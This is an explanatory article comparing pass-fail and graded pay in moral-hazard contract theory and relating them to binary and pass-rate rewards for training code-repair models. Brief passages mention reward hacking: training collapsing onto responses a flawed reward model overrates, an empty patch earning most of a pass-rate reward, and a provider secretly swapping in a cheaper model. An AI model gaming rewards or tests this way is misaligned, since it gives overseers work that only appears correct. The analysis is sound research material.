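# Pass-fail and graded rewards under rich monitoring, from wage contracts to trained AI models

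## Hidden actions, noisy signals and two ways to reward

A binary reward has two levels, one for work that passes a test and one for work that fails it. A graded reward has more than two. Anyone who trains a language model to repair software has to choose between them. Suppose the model receives a bug report and submits a patch, and a grading program then runs fifty hidden tests on it. If forty-nine tests succeed and one fails, a binary reward that requires every test to succeed would give the patch nothing, while a graded reward could give it 98 percent of the full reward.

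Fifty tests is a realistic number. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 repair tasks from public Python projects. Each task has at least one test that fails before the repair and should pass after it, plus a median of 51 tests that check that the rest of the program still works. The count varies a good deal between tasks. In *SWE-rebench* (2025), a later collection of 21,336 tasks, the median is 31 tests and the mean is 105, because a minority of tasks have several hundred.

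Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, set the two rewards side by side. Let o₁, …, oₙ be the results of n tests, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then:

binary reward = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

pass-rate reward = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ) / n

They call the binary version a standard recipe for training software agents and the pass rate a natural alternative. The pass rate is linear in the average test result, but a graded reward doesn't have to be. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the fraction of tests that a program passes before its first failure. A program that first fails at test 41 of 50 therefore earns 0.64, while a linear rule would give it 0.8.

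The binary reward gives the same score to a patch that nearly works and one that breaks the program. The pass rate distinguishes them, but on a task where one test checks the repair and 51 check everything else, an empty patch would receive 51/52 of the reward, again about 98 percent.

### The hidden-action problem

Economists have studied the same choice in wage contracts since the 1970s, under the name of moral hazard or the hidden-action problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as a worker, to take an action that takes effort. The principal cannot see the action, only signals that depend on both the action and luck. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a lawyer serving a client and a doctor treating a patient as further examples. His *Lecture Slides* (2016), for a course at MIT, set out the order of events. The principal offers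 a contract, and the agent accepts or walks away. An agent who accepts chooses how hard to work, luck affects the outcome, and the principal pays according to that outcome.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study a version in which the principal has many signals. In one of their examples, a factory worker assembles a part and an automatic system then scans it n times for errors. The agent picks one action from a finite list, the n signals are independent draws from a distribution that depends on that action, and a contract assigns a wage w to every possible sequence of signals. The target action a* is the one the principal wants, c(a) is the agent's cost of taking action a, and u(w) is the agent's utility from wage w. The contract has to satisfy two conditions.

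Participation: E[u(w) | a*] − c(a*) ≥ 0

Incentive: E[u(w) | a*] − c(a*) ≥ E[u(w) | a] − c(a), for every other action a

The participation constraint requires that the agent be willing to accept the contract, where the value of the agent's next-best option is set to zero. The incentive constraint requires that the target action be the agent's best choice under the contract. E[· | a] is the average over signals when the agent takes action a.

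If the principal could observe the action perfectly, the incentive constraint would cost her nothing. She would pay a flat wage for a*, just high enough for the agent to accept, and much less for anything else. Her payoff in that case is the first-best, and the gap is how far her actual payoff falls short of it. Since Frick and colleagues hold the target action fixed, their gap is the extra wage she pays on average because she cannot observe the action.

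### Why random pay costs more than certain pay

The gap arises because most people are risk-averse, which means they value a gamble below its average payout. A principal could pay more after good signals and less after bad ones while keeping the average wage the same, but a risk-averse worker would value that pay less than a fixed wage.

Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of the wage, and the target action costs 10 units of utility. A certain wage of 100 is then just acceptable, because √100 = 10. Now let a coin decide between a wage of 64 and a wage of 144. The agent's average utility is (8 + 12)/2 = 10, so the agent still accepts, but the average wage is 104. The principal pays 4 more for the same work. (With square-root utility the surcharge always equals the variance of the agent's utility, here 2² = 4.)

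A flat wage avoids the surcharge but gives the agent no reason to work. Suppose careful work lowers the agent's utility by 10 units and careless work lowers it by 6. The principal has a single test, which careful work passes 90 percent of the time and careless work 50 percent. Being careful raises the chance of the high wage by 0.4 but lowers utility by 4 more units, so the two wages must differ by at least 4/0.4 = 10 units of utility. The cheapest such contract that the agent will accept gives 11 units for a pass and 1 for a fail, which means wages of 121 and 1. The average wage is 0.9 × 121 + 0.1 × 1 = 109, which is 9 more than the first-best of 100.

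A more accurate test narrows the gap between the wages. If careful work passes 99 percent of the time and careless work 19 percent, the wages need to differ by only 5 units. A careful agent almost never receives the low wage, and the average wage is about 100.25.

In this model, as Holmström points out, the principal always ends up paying for the agent's risk, because she has to make the contract attractive enough to accept. He also lists three cases in which the gap disappears. In the first, there is no uncertainty. In the second, the agent is indifferent to risk, so the principal can in effect rent out the business for a fixed fee and let the agent keep whatever it earns. In the third, some signal could only have come from slacking, so the principal can punish it without ever punishing a diligent agent. Frick and colleagues rule out all three cases by assuming that no signal reveals the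 action for certain and that the agent is strictly risk averse. They describe the second assumption as essential to their analysis.

### How much one signal reveals

Holmström shows that when the agent chooses between two actions, pay under the best possible contract depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result under the target action divided by its probability under the deviation. Pay rises with that ratio. With many signals, this contract usually needs many wage levels and an awkward formula linking them, and employers seldom write such contracts. Researchers therefore study how well simpler contracts perform, including binary and linear ones. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to the average signal.

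*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows, and the lecture restates, that an additional signal, even an imperfect one, improves a contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the existing signals lack. For example, if fifty tests always pass or fail together, using all fifty is no better than using one.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much information a signal carries about which of two distributions produced it. For distributions P and Q it is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

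KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The single test above behaves like a coin. For a careless worker it is a fair coin, and for a careful worker it is a coin that lands heads (a pass) 90 percent of the time. The two divergences are:

KL(fair ‖ biased) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(biased ‖ fair) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

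They differ because a tail is stronger evidence than a head. A tail is five times as probable from the fair coin as from the biased one, while a head is only 1.8 times as probable from the biased coin as from the fair one. Evidence builds quickly when the coin is fair, because tails are common, and more slowly when it is biased, because most tosses are heads. Any formula that contains a KL divergence therefore has to specify the direction.

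### Training a model by reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and this distribution is its policy. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples several responses from the policy, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, sampled 16 programs for each of 64 problems at every step and took 768 steps. In one of their two algorithms, the yardstick for each program is the mean reward of the other fifteen. If four of the sixteen pass under a binary reward, each passing program gets a push of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and each failing one a push of 0 − 4/15 ≈ −0.27. Many developers add a KL penalty, which charges the policy π for moving away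 from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the resulting objective as

maximise E[reward] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters most when the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict human preferences. Without the penalty, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. When tests supply the score, some researchers leave the penalty out. In one comparison in *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it raised a small model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems only from 53.4 to 54.0 percent. Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues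 both set the penalty to zero, so a theoretical result that relies on it does not automatically apply to the coding experiments.

### Two meanings of convergence

In Frick and colleagues' model, the convergence rate is the speed at which the gap shrinks as n, the number of signals about one action, grows. A gap that shrinks like 1/n halves when the principal doubles the number of signals. A gap that shrinks exponentially falls by a roughly constant factor with each additional signal, which is far faster once n is large. The model involves no learning, because the agent understands the contract, acts once and gets paid.

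Machine-learning researchers usually use the word to mean progress over training steps instead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies how long training takes to raise the expected true reward by a given amount, and proves that progress is slow when the scores of a model's initial responses vary too little. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) studies the same kind of rate for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check, and notes that pass-or-fail scores provide little information for each update.

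Perfect monitoring does not guarantee that a model learns anything. Suppose the tests are flawless, but a problem is so hard that all sixteen sampled programs fail. The grader has judged every program correctly, so in the economist's sense the monitoring is perfect. Under a binary reward, however, every program scores zero, every push is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Adding more tests would not help. With fifty tests per program, there are sixteen actions with fifty signals each, rather than 800 signals about one action, and n is at most fifty.

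### The theorem and its transfer

Frick and colleagues proved that binary contracts can approach the first-best exponentially fast as n grows, while linear contracts approach it much more slowly. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the ranking reverses when the agent can vary effort continuously. Part of the question is therefore to work out mathematically which assumptions favor each contract, and by how much.

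The other part is whether either ranking applies to a model in training. In most work that brings contract theory to machine learning, the agent is still a person or a company. In Liu and colleagues' model, it is a human annotator whom an AI company pays to compare pairs of responses. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier studies by Saig and colleagues, one about a contractor who trains a classifier for a client and one about a provider of generated text who could secretly substitute a cheaper model. The contracts derived in the first study have a threshold, much like a pass mark. All of these agents bear costs and receive money, so the economic model fits them fairly well.

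*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats the language model itself as the agent and the organisation that adopts it as the principal. The analogy is fairly natural, because developers cannot fully observe what a model does and have to reward it on imperfect evidence. But a model in training cannot turn down a contract, and its reward takes the form of a change to its parameters. Before applying either ranking to model training, one has to establish what, if anything, corresponds to the participation constraint, the cost of effort and risk aversion. One also has to check whether the errors in fifty tests of a patch are as independent as those in the fifty scans of a factory part are assumed to be.

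## Why two wage levels approach the ideal payoff faster than linear pay

Frick and colleagues first posted their paper on binary and linear contracts in April 2023 and revised it in July 2024. No journal seems to have published it yet. In 2026 Ishii still listed it as a working paper on his website. Penn State's list of his journal articles did not include it, though the list was recent enough to include a 2026 paper by the same three authors.

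### What the theorem assumes

Their model, introduced earlier with the example of the scanned factory part, rests on six assumptions.

1. The agent acts once and chooses from a finite list of actions. The actions need not have any order, and each can have several dimensions, such as speed and care.
2. The agent is strictly risk-averse, and the value he puts on one more dollar falls towards zero as his wage rises.
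3. Wages have a floor. It can be as low as one likes, but it has to be low enough that the agent would sooner quit than take even the easiest action at that wage.
4. Given the action, the n signals are independent draws from the same distribution.
5. Any two actions produce different signal distributions, but no signal is possible under one action and impossible under another.
6. The principal knows these distributions, along with the agent's utility function and the cost of each action.

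Binary contracts approach the ideal payoff at an exponential rate only if the agent has a finite list of actions. Liu and colleagues proved that the contracts lose this rate when there is a continuum of effort levels. Frick and colleagues point out a similar problem when the agent can change his action as often as signals arrive.

The wage floor is there to exclude an older trick. The economist James Mirrlees showed that a principal who can impose unlimited fines needs only one signal, even a very imprecise one, to get as close to the first-best as she likes. The signal just has to have some results that are enormously more likely after a deviation than after the target action. She reserves a ruinous fine for those results. A diligent agent almost never pays it, and the threat keeps him diligent. Economists call this a "shoot the agent" contract. With a floor on wages the trick is unavailable,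 and the contracts that Frick and colleagues construct are quite different: an agent who deviates loses a moderate amount, almost for certain. (If the floor is so high that the agent would happily accept it and slack off, binary contracts still achieve the best possible rate, but the rate is lower and the pass mark has to be stricter.)

Independence is less important, because the theorem also holds for some kinds of correlation between successive signals, provided the accumulated evidence still settles on a different average for each action. The sixth assumption is implicit in the model. The principal needs to know the distributions to decide how much weight to give each signal, and the agent's utility and costs to calculate the two wages.

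### The two rates

Take every action that costs the agent less than the target action a*, and compute KL(deviation ‖ target) from the distributions of a single signal. Let D be the smallest of these numbers. It belongs to the deviation that is hardest to detect. Theorem 1 is then:

gap under the best contract of any form = exp[−Dn + o(n)]

gap under the best binary contract = exp[−Dn + o(n)]

Actions that cost the agent more than a* don't matter here, because a wage that only just compensates him for a* wouldn't cover their cost.

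For the earlier worker, who passes a test 90 percent of the time if careful and 50 percent if careless, D is 0.51. Since e^(−0.51) = 0.6, each further test removes roughly 40 percent of the remaining gap. If the worker can also slack in a subtler way that lowers his pass rate only to 80 percent, D falls to 0.044, the divergence for that deviation. Each test then removes only about 4 percent of the gap, and the principal needs more than eleven times as many tests for the same effect.

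The agent's attitude to risk and the size of his costs don't appear in D. The gap is larger when the agent is more risk-averse, but the rate is the same.

Frick and colleagues define linear contracts broadly. The principal may attach any amount of money to each possible value of a signal, and the wage is the sum over all n signals. A pass rate has this form. For all such schemes, Proposition 1 gives:

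gap under the best linear contract ≥ K/n + o(1/n)

where K is a positive constant. The proof needs a mild condition on the agent's utility function, which the forms that economists commonly use satisfy. The gap is exactly K/n, up to smaller terms, if the floor is low enough and the signal distribution under a* is not a mixture of the distributions under other actions. Since an exponential eventually falls below any multiple of 1/n, the principal does better with a binary contract than with a linear one once n is large enough, whatever the agent's preferences.

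Theorem 1 doesn't specify how large n must be, because it includes the term o(n), which stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. Multiplying a gap by 1,000 adds only 6.9 to the exponent, which o(n) absorbs, so a contract whose gap is a thousand times as large at every n has the same rate. A gap of exp(−0.5n + 5√n) also has a rate of 0.5, although it still equals 1 at n = 100. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that a convergence rate gives no information about any particular n, and they work through a numerical example partly for this reason.

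The paper also expresses the gap between the best binary contract and the best contract of any form as a quantity of data. For any small fraction, say 1 percent, a binary contract with 1.01n signals costs the principal less than the best possible contract with n signals once n is large enough. The additional signals lower the exponent by 0.01Dn, which eventually outweighs any o(n) term. The paper compares this to Bulow and Klemperer's result about auctions, in which a seller gains more from one additional bidder than from switching to the ideal auction design. A principal with plenty of data might therefore reasonably prefer to collect a little more and keep the contract simple.

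### Why pay has to be flat near the typical score

The proof starts from the cost of risk. Let v be the utility that the agent gets from his wage, and let h(v) be the wage that gives him utility v. The principal can set the wages so that the agent only just accepts, which means that his average utility under the target action equals its cost, c(a*). The first-best wage is h(c(a*)), and so

gap = E[h(v)] − h(E[v]) ≈ ½ h″(c(a*)) × Var(v)

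where the averages and the variance are over the signals that the target action produces. With square-root utility, as before, the gap equals the variance exactly. The principal's problem is now to make the agent's utility vary as little as possible without removing his reason to work.

#### A test makes the variance exponentially small

The principal first combines the signals into a score L, the average over all n signals of

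ln [probability under the target action / probability under the deviation]

For the worker, each success counts as ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 in the average and each failure as ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. A careful worker scores 0.37 on average and a careless one −0.51. These are the two KL divergences from before, with a minus sign on the second. Because each test has only two possible results, the score rises with the number of successes, so the principal can set her pass mark as a number of successes.

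Suppose the employer runs twenty tests and pays the high wage for at least twelve successes. A careful worker falls short about six times in 100,000, while a careless one gets the high wage a quarter of the time, so being careful raises the chance of the high wage by 0.748. Being careful also takes 4 more units of utility from the worker than being careless, so the two wages have to differ by 4/0.748 ≈ 5.3 units of utility. The variance of a careful worker's utility is then 0.00006 × 5.3² ≈ 0.0017. The gap from the ideal payoff is the same size, compared with 9 when there was one test, on a first-best wage of 100.

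As n grows, a binary contract of this kind leads to two fixed utilities, c(a*) for a pass and the cost of the deviation for a fail. For the worker these are 10 and 6. The variance is then close to 16 times the chance that a careful worker fails, and what remains is to find out how quickly this chance shrinks. The lower the pass mark, the quicker it does, but the mark has to stay above the careless worker's average, or he would usually pass as well. (Setting the mark this low lets many careless workers through when n is small, but with rich data false positives have little effect on the cost.)

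Put the mark just above half of the tests, then. A careful worker fails if his record looks like a careless one. The chance that he succeeds in exactly half of n tests is

C(n, n/2) × 0.9^(n/2) × 0.1^(n/2) = [C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ] × 0.6ⁿ

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose which tests he passes. The part in square brackets is the chance that a fair coin lands heads in exactly half of n tosses. It shrinks only like 1/√n, so it disappears into the o(n) term. The part that counts is 0.6ⁿ, which is e^(−0.51n).

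The same holds in general. By Sanov's theorem, a standard result in probability, the chance that n draws from a distribution Q have the frequencies of another distribution P is roughly exp[−n KL(P ‖ Q)]. When the pass mark is just above the deviation's average score, a diligent agent who fails has most likely produced a record typical of the deviation. The probability of a false negative therefore decays at the rate KL(deviation ‖ target), which is why the theorem uses the divergence in that direction. A mark that stays a fixed distance above the deviation's average gives a slightly lower rate, so the principal must move the mark towards that average as n grows to attain D exactly.

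With more than two actions, the principal calculates a separate score against each lower-effort deviation and pays the high wage only if the agent passes every test. The chance of failure then depends mostly on the deviation that is hardest to detect.

#### No other contract converges faster

Now suppose that pay still rises with the score around the value that a diligent agent typically gets. The score is an average of n independent terms, so its variance is some constant σ² divided by n. If utility is a smooth function f of the score, its variance is about

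f′(m)² × σ²/n

where m is the typical score under the target action. Unless the slope f′(m) is zero, the variance can't shrink faster than 1/n, and neither can the gap.

Suppose the worker's utility from pay is 1 + 10 × (share of tests passed). A careful worker then gets 10 units on average and a careless one gets 6, so both constraints hold exactly. The variance of the careful worker's utility is 100 × 0.09/n = 9/n. With twenty tests the gap is 0.45, about 260 times the 0.0017 under the binary contract. The careful worker sometimes passes seventeen tests and sometimes nineteen. The principal learns almost nothing about his effort from this difference, but she has to compensate him for the resulting changes in pay.

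Any contract with an exponential rate must therefore be flat around m, and the width of the flat stretch depends on how fast the variance shrinks. Suppose the variance shrinks like e^(−λn), and the diligent agent reaches some range of low scores with a probability that shrinks more slowly. If pay there differed noticeably from pay at the typical score, those scores alone would contribute too much variance, so pay must become nearly constant over the whole range.

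If λ were larger than D, this constant stretch would have to include the typical score of an agent who deviates, because a diligent agent reaches such scores with a probability of about e^(−Dn). Both actions would then earn almost the same pay, and the agent would choose the one that takes less effort. So no contract can have a rate above D. A binary contract with a lenient pass mark achieves this rate because it makes the constant stretch as wide as possible without including the deviating agent's typical score.

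The slow rate therefore comes from pay that varies around the typical score, not from having more than two wage levels. A contract that pays one wage for every score above the pass mark, and makes further deductions for extremely low scores, can converge as fast as a binary one. Frick and colleagues' result shows that binary contracts converge faster than linear ones, but not that they converge faster than every graded contract. The best contract is usually graded, and by definition it costs the principal no more than a binary contract at any n.

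### A worked example with normal signals

In the paper's numerical example, the agent either works or doesn't. Working lowers his utility by 0.8 units, and not working doesn't lower it. His utility from a wage w is 1 − e^(−0.1w). A wage of zero gives him the same utility as his outside option, and no wage can give him more than 1 unit. Each signal is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 if he works and 0 if he doesn't. The first-best wage, which gives him 0.8 units of utility, is −10 ln 0.2 ≈ 16.1. D is ½.

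The optimal linear contract has a closed form. If x̄ is the average signal, the wage is

w = 16.1 × x̄ + 12.95/n

and the gap is 12.95/n. The slope stays at 16.1 however many signals there are, because the agent has to gain that much on average by working. More signals only make x̄ steadier. With ten signals, a working agent's pay averages 17.4 with a standard deviation of 5.1, and the principal pays 1.3 more than the first-best to make up for the risk.

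For a binary contract, let p₁ be the chance of passing for an agent who works and p₀ the chance for one who doesn't. The participation and incentive constraints fix the two utility levels:

pass: 0.8 × (1 − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀)

fail: −0.8 × p₀/(p₁ − p₀)

With ten signals and a pass mark of x̄ = 0.1, a working agent passes 99.8 percent of the time and an idle one 38 percent. The agent earns 16.24 for passing and pays a fine of 3.9 for failing. The average wage is about 16.19, only 0.10 above the first-best.

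Frick and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap under the best contract of this binary form:

16e^(−n/2) / (0.2 − 2e^(−n/2))

The bound applies when there are five or more signals. The table compares it with the exact gaps for the linear contract and for the binary contract with a pass mark of 0.1.

| Signals (n) | Linear gap | Binary gap, pass mark 0.1 | Upper bound on the best binary gap |
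|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 4.7 | none |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | none |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.70 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The bound is very loose when n is small, so on its own it could give the false impression that linear pay is better up to about eight signals. Frick and colleagues derive it from a contract with a pass mark of 0 and replace the exact chance of a false negative with a simpler, larger expression. At six signals, the actual gap for that contract is about 0.44, while the bound is 7.9.

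Linear pay does better when data are very scarce. With three signals, it is slightly cheaper than the binary contract with a pass mark of 0.1, although lowering the mark to 0 would cut the binary gap to 3.4 and make the binary contract cheaper. With two signals, the linear gap is 6.5 and the binary gap with a pass mark of 0 is 10.9. With one signal, that binary contract doesn't work because the high wage would have to give the agent more than 1 unit of utility.

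Beyond this point the difference grows quickly. To match the binary contract's gap at ten signals, a linear contract needs about 130 signals. To match it at twenty, a linear contract needs about 11,000. (The linear contract even gets a small advantage in this comparison. A normal signal can take any value, so linear pay sometimes falls below the wage floor, which the calculation ignores. Frick and colleagues note that imposing the floor would leave the gap at order 1/n.)

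These figures depend on how informative each signal is. In the example, the average signal differs by one standard deviation between the two actions. If it differed by only a tenth of that, the principal would need a hundred times as many signals for the same precision. With the pass mark adjusted in proportion, the ranking of the two contracts would then reverse between 300 and 400 signals instead of between three and four. To judge whether her data are rich in the sense of the theorem, a principal therefore has to know both how many signals she has and how much each one reveals about the deviation that is hardest to detect.

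### What the best contract turns into

Proposition 2 concerns the best contract of any form, which Frick and colleagues show becomes binary in the limit. With two actions, the agent's utility v at score L satisfies

h′(v) = λ + κ(1 − e^(−nL))

unless this would take his wage below the floor, in which case he gets the floor. Here λ and κ are the shadow prices of the participation and incentive constraints, meaning the amount that the principal would save if each constraint were slightly looser. As data accumulate, the incentive constraint becomes cheap to satisfy, and κ shrinks roughly like e^(−Dn). The term κe^(−nL) is then about e^(−n(D + L)). For scores above −D it vanishes and the wage is constant. For scores below −D it explodes and pushes the wage down to the floor. Since −D is the average score of an agent who deviates, the limiting contract has two wages and the most lenient pass mark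 possible.

The high wage is the first-best wage, as in the contracts that prove Theorem 1, but the low wage differs. In the normal example with a pass mark of 0.1, the fine for failing disappears as n grows, and the low wage tends to zero. In the limit of the best contracts, the low wage is instead the floor, which the example places at −6.9 or below. A harsher punishment costs the principal little once a diligent agent almost never fails. The choice between these low wages doesn't affect the convergence rate.

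Proposition 2 adds some support for binary pay, but it doesn't imply Theorem 1. The proposition doesn't establish how fast a contract becomes binary in the limit, and the change could be slow.

### Settings where two wages are exactly optimal

In the standard model with a risk-averse agent, a binary contract is optimal only if the likelihood ratio takes only two values, as with a single pass-or-fail test. Economists had already found several ways to make binary pay exactly optimal with richer signals, each of which changes the agent's preferences or the monitoring.

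Several of these models assume the agent's utility is linear in money. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) explains in its review of this work that choosing the wages then becomes a linear programming problem. Its solution lies at a corner, which can mean a base wage and a single bonus when the lowest and highest wages are limited.

In *Binary Payment Schemes*, Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (2010) derive binary pay from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In their model, the agent compares the wage he receives with every other wage he thought he might receive. In an example from the working-paper version, *The Optimality of Simple Contracts* (2008), an employee gets $5,000 for good performance, $4,400 for mediocre and $4,000 for bad. After a bad result, he feels losses of $400 relative to the middle wage and $1,000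 relative to the top one, each weighted by how likely he thought that wage was.

The employer has to compensate him in advance for these expected losses. If the three results are equally likely, they come to

(600 + 400 + 1,000) / 9 ≈ $222

before any multiplication for the strength of his loss aversion. The same sum can be split by steps in the wage scale. The $600 step between mediocre and good contributes 600 × ⅓ × ⅔ ≈ $133, because the agent ends up above it a third of the time and below it two-thirds of the time. The $400 step contributes about $89. The cost of each step is proportional to its height, and so is the incentive it provides when the agent has no ordinary risk aversion. The employer therefore does best to put the whole difference in pay into the one step that gives the most incentive per dollar of expected loss, which leaves two wages.

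With ordinary risk aversion, the cost of a pay step rises faster than its size, so it is worth spreading the difference in pay over many small steps. In that case, Herweg and colleagues recover the usual result that pay rises strictly with the evidence of effort. They also find that binary pay remains optimal when a small amount of ordinary risk aversion is added to loss aversion. Frick and colleagues don't need loss aversion, but they show only that binary pay approaches the ideal payoff at the optimal rate.

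Georgiadis and Szentes keep the risk-averse agent and let the principal design the monitoring. The agent picks an effort level a from a continuum, and the principal watches a running record that drifts upwards at speed a, with random noise. Watching costs her a fixed amount per unit of time. She chooses when to stop and what to pay, and the contract specifies both.

Pay depends on how far the record is ahead of or behind the path that the target effort would produce on average. The best rule is to set one limit above this path and one below it, and stop monitoring as soon as the record hits either. The agent gets a bonus at the upper limit and only the minimum wage at the lower one. For example, if the limits are 2 above and 1 below, an agent who exerts the target effort reaches the upper one a third of the time, because his average deviation from the path must be zero. In suitable units,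 the expected monitoring time equals the variance of the final deviation, which here is ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2.

Two limits are enough for a geometric reason. Suppose we attach a Lagrange multiplier to the incentive constraint and plot the principal's total cost, including the multiplier term, against the final deviation. She can generate any distribution of final deviations with an average of zero, and wants the one with the lowest average cost. That lowest average lies on a straight line between two points of the graph, so she needs only two final values. The difficult part of the proof is to show that some multiplier is consistent with the distribution she would choose given it. Georgiadis and Szentes treat the multiplier and the distribution as the moves of two opponents in a zero-sum game, and prove that the game has a unique equilibrium.

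The result holds for constant absolute risk aversion, as in the normal example above, and for constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient above one-half. If the agent is less risk-averse, with a coefficient below one-half, the principal can come arbitrarily close to the first-best with a base wage and a very large bonus that the agent rarely receives. This scheme is also binary, but its pass mark is extremely strict rather than lenient.

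Binary pay can be exactly optimal largely because the principal is free to stop observing at any moment. Georgiadis and Szentes point out that if she had to rely on one normal signal, even one whose precision she could choose in advance, the best wage would differ for every value of the signal. The average of n normal signals in Frick and colleagues' example is such a signal. So for the same type of agent, binary pay is exactly optimal when the principal decides as she goes how much to observe, but only close to optimal when she receives a fixed batch of n signals.

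## Where to set the pass mark

A principal who pays two wages must also decide how good the signals must be for her to pay the higher one. In the earlier example from Frick and colleagues, each signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the agent works and 0 if he idles. With twenty signals, the average signal has a standard deviation of 0.22. If the pass mark is 0.5, halfway between the two means, about 1.3 percent of agents who work fail and the same share of those who idle pass. If it is 0.1, only about 3 in 100,000 agents who work fail, but 33 percent of those who idle pass.

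A pass mark of 0.5 is clearly better for finding out who worked, but 0.1 is far better for setting pay. With a first-best wage of 16.1, the mark of 0.1 leaves a gap of about 0.001. The mark of 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.32, which is about half the gap under the best linear contract.

### Why false negatives cost more than false positives

Let f be the probability of a false negative, q the probability of a false positive, and k the extra utility that the target action costs the agent. Working raises his chance of the high wage from q to 1 − f, so to make work worthwhile the two wages must differ by k/(1 − f − q) units of utility. An agent who works receives the low wage with probability f. The variance of his utility, which drives the gap, is therefore

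f(1 − f) × [k / (1 − f − q)]²

For small f, halving f halves the variance. The false-positive rate q appears only in the denominator, where its effect is limited. At q = 33 percent, false positives multiply the variance by 1/0.67², or about 2.2, so eliminating them would cut it by only a little more than half. Moving the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.1 lets more idle agents pass, which roughly doubles the variance, but it also fails fewer agents who work, which divides the variance by about 440.

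With a poor test, the two errors matter about equally. If each has a probability of 25 percent, one more percentage point of false negatives raises the variance by 7 percent, and one more point of false positives raises it by 4 percent. With twenty signals and a pass mark of 0.1, one more point of false negatives would multiply the variance by about 360, while one more point of false positives would raise it by 3 percent.

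Frick and colleagues explain the difference through the two constraints. A false positive makes idling more attractive, which affects only the incentive constraint, while a false negative makes working less attractive, which affects both the incentive and participation constraints. With rich data, the incentive constraint becomes easy to satisfy, so false positives matter much less.

### Why a lenient mark still deters

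It may seem odd that an agent would bother to work when he could idle and pass a third of the time. But he compares what he can expect from each choice. With the mark at 0.1, he earns 16.10 for passing and pays a fine of 3.29 for failing, which are worth 0.80 and −0.39 units of utility to him. If he works, he almost always gets the 0.80, and this just covers his effort. If he idles, he can expect

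0.33 × 0.80 − 0.67 × 0.39 ≈ 0

which is no better than quitting. A cent more for passing is enough to tip him towards work.

Idling costs him 67 percentage points of his chance at the high wage. Under the mark of 0.5 it would cost him 97 points, so the principal could set the wages closer together, 0.82 units apart instead of 1.19. That saves her little, because an agent who works would then receive the low wage hundreds of times as often. She also never pays the idle third, since the contract makes working the agent's best choice. (This reasoning needs an agent who anticipates his wages. A model in training learns from attempts it has already made, including bad ones that passed.)

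Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, derive the same two payments for an agent who runs a physical system, such as a generator on a power grid, while the principal sees only noisy measurements of it. They also prove that the best pass rule for a two-payment contract is a likelihood-ratio test, in which the agent passes if the measurements are at least κ times as probable under high effort as under low effort. The principal therefore only has to choose κ and the two payments. In their formula, the low payment is a fine whenever a low-effort agent has any chance of passing, and the fine grows with that chance.

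### Stein's lemma

Statisticians knew the rate in Frick and colleagues' theorem long before economists applied it to pay. Suppose a statistician has n independent draws and knows that they all come from P or all from Q. She can mistake P for Q or Q for P, and any threshold that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Stein's lemma tells her how rare she can make one of them if she only has to keep the other below a fixed level ε. As Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, present it, if she may mistake P for Q with probability at most ε, the smallest achievable probability of mistaking Q for P is

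exp[−n KL(P ‖ Q) + o(n)]

Let P be the signal distribution under the deviation and Q the signal distribution under the target action. Mistaking P for Q is then a false positive, and mistaking Q for P is a false negative. The rate is KL(deviation ‖ target), as in Theorem 1.

The rate doesn't depend on the tolerance ε. A principal who accepts false positives 1 percent of the time gets the same exponent as one who accepts them 33 percent of the time, because their pass marks converge. In the normal example, holding false positives at 1 percent requires a mark of 2.33/√n, which is 0.52 with 20 signals, 0.23 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000. Holding them at 33 percent requires marks of about 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Both marks fall towards 0, the average score of an idle agent.

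If she instead keeps the mark at a fixed value m between 0 and 1, both errors shrink exponentially:

false negatives = exp[−n(1 − m)²/2 + o(n)]

false positives = exp[−nm²/2 + o(n)]

At m = 0.5 both decay rates are 1/8. At m = 0.1 the decay rate is 0.405 for false negatives and 0.005 for false positives. As m falls to 0, the decay rate for false negatives rises to ½, the value of D in this example. In the baseline model the principal gains almost nothing from making false positives exponentially rare, so she should let their decay rate fall to 0.

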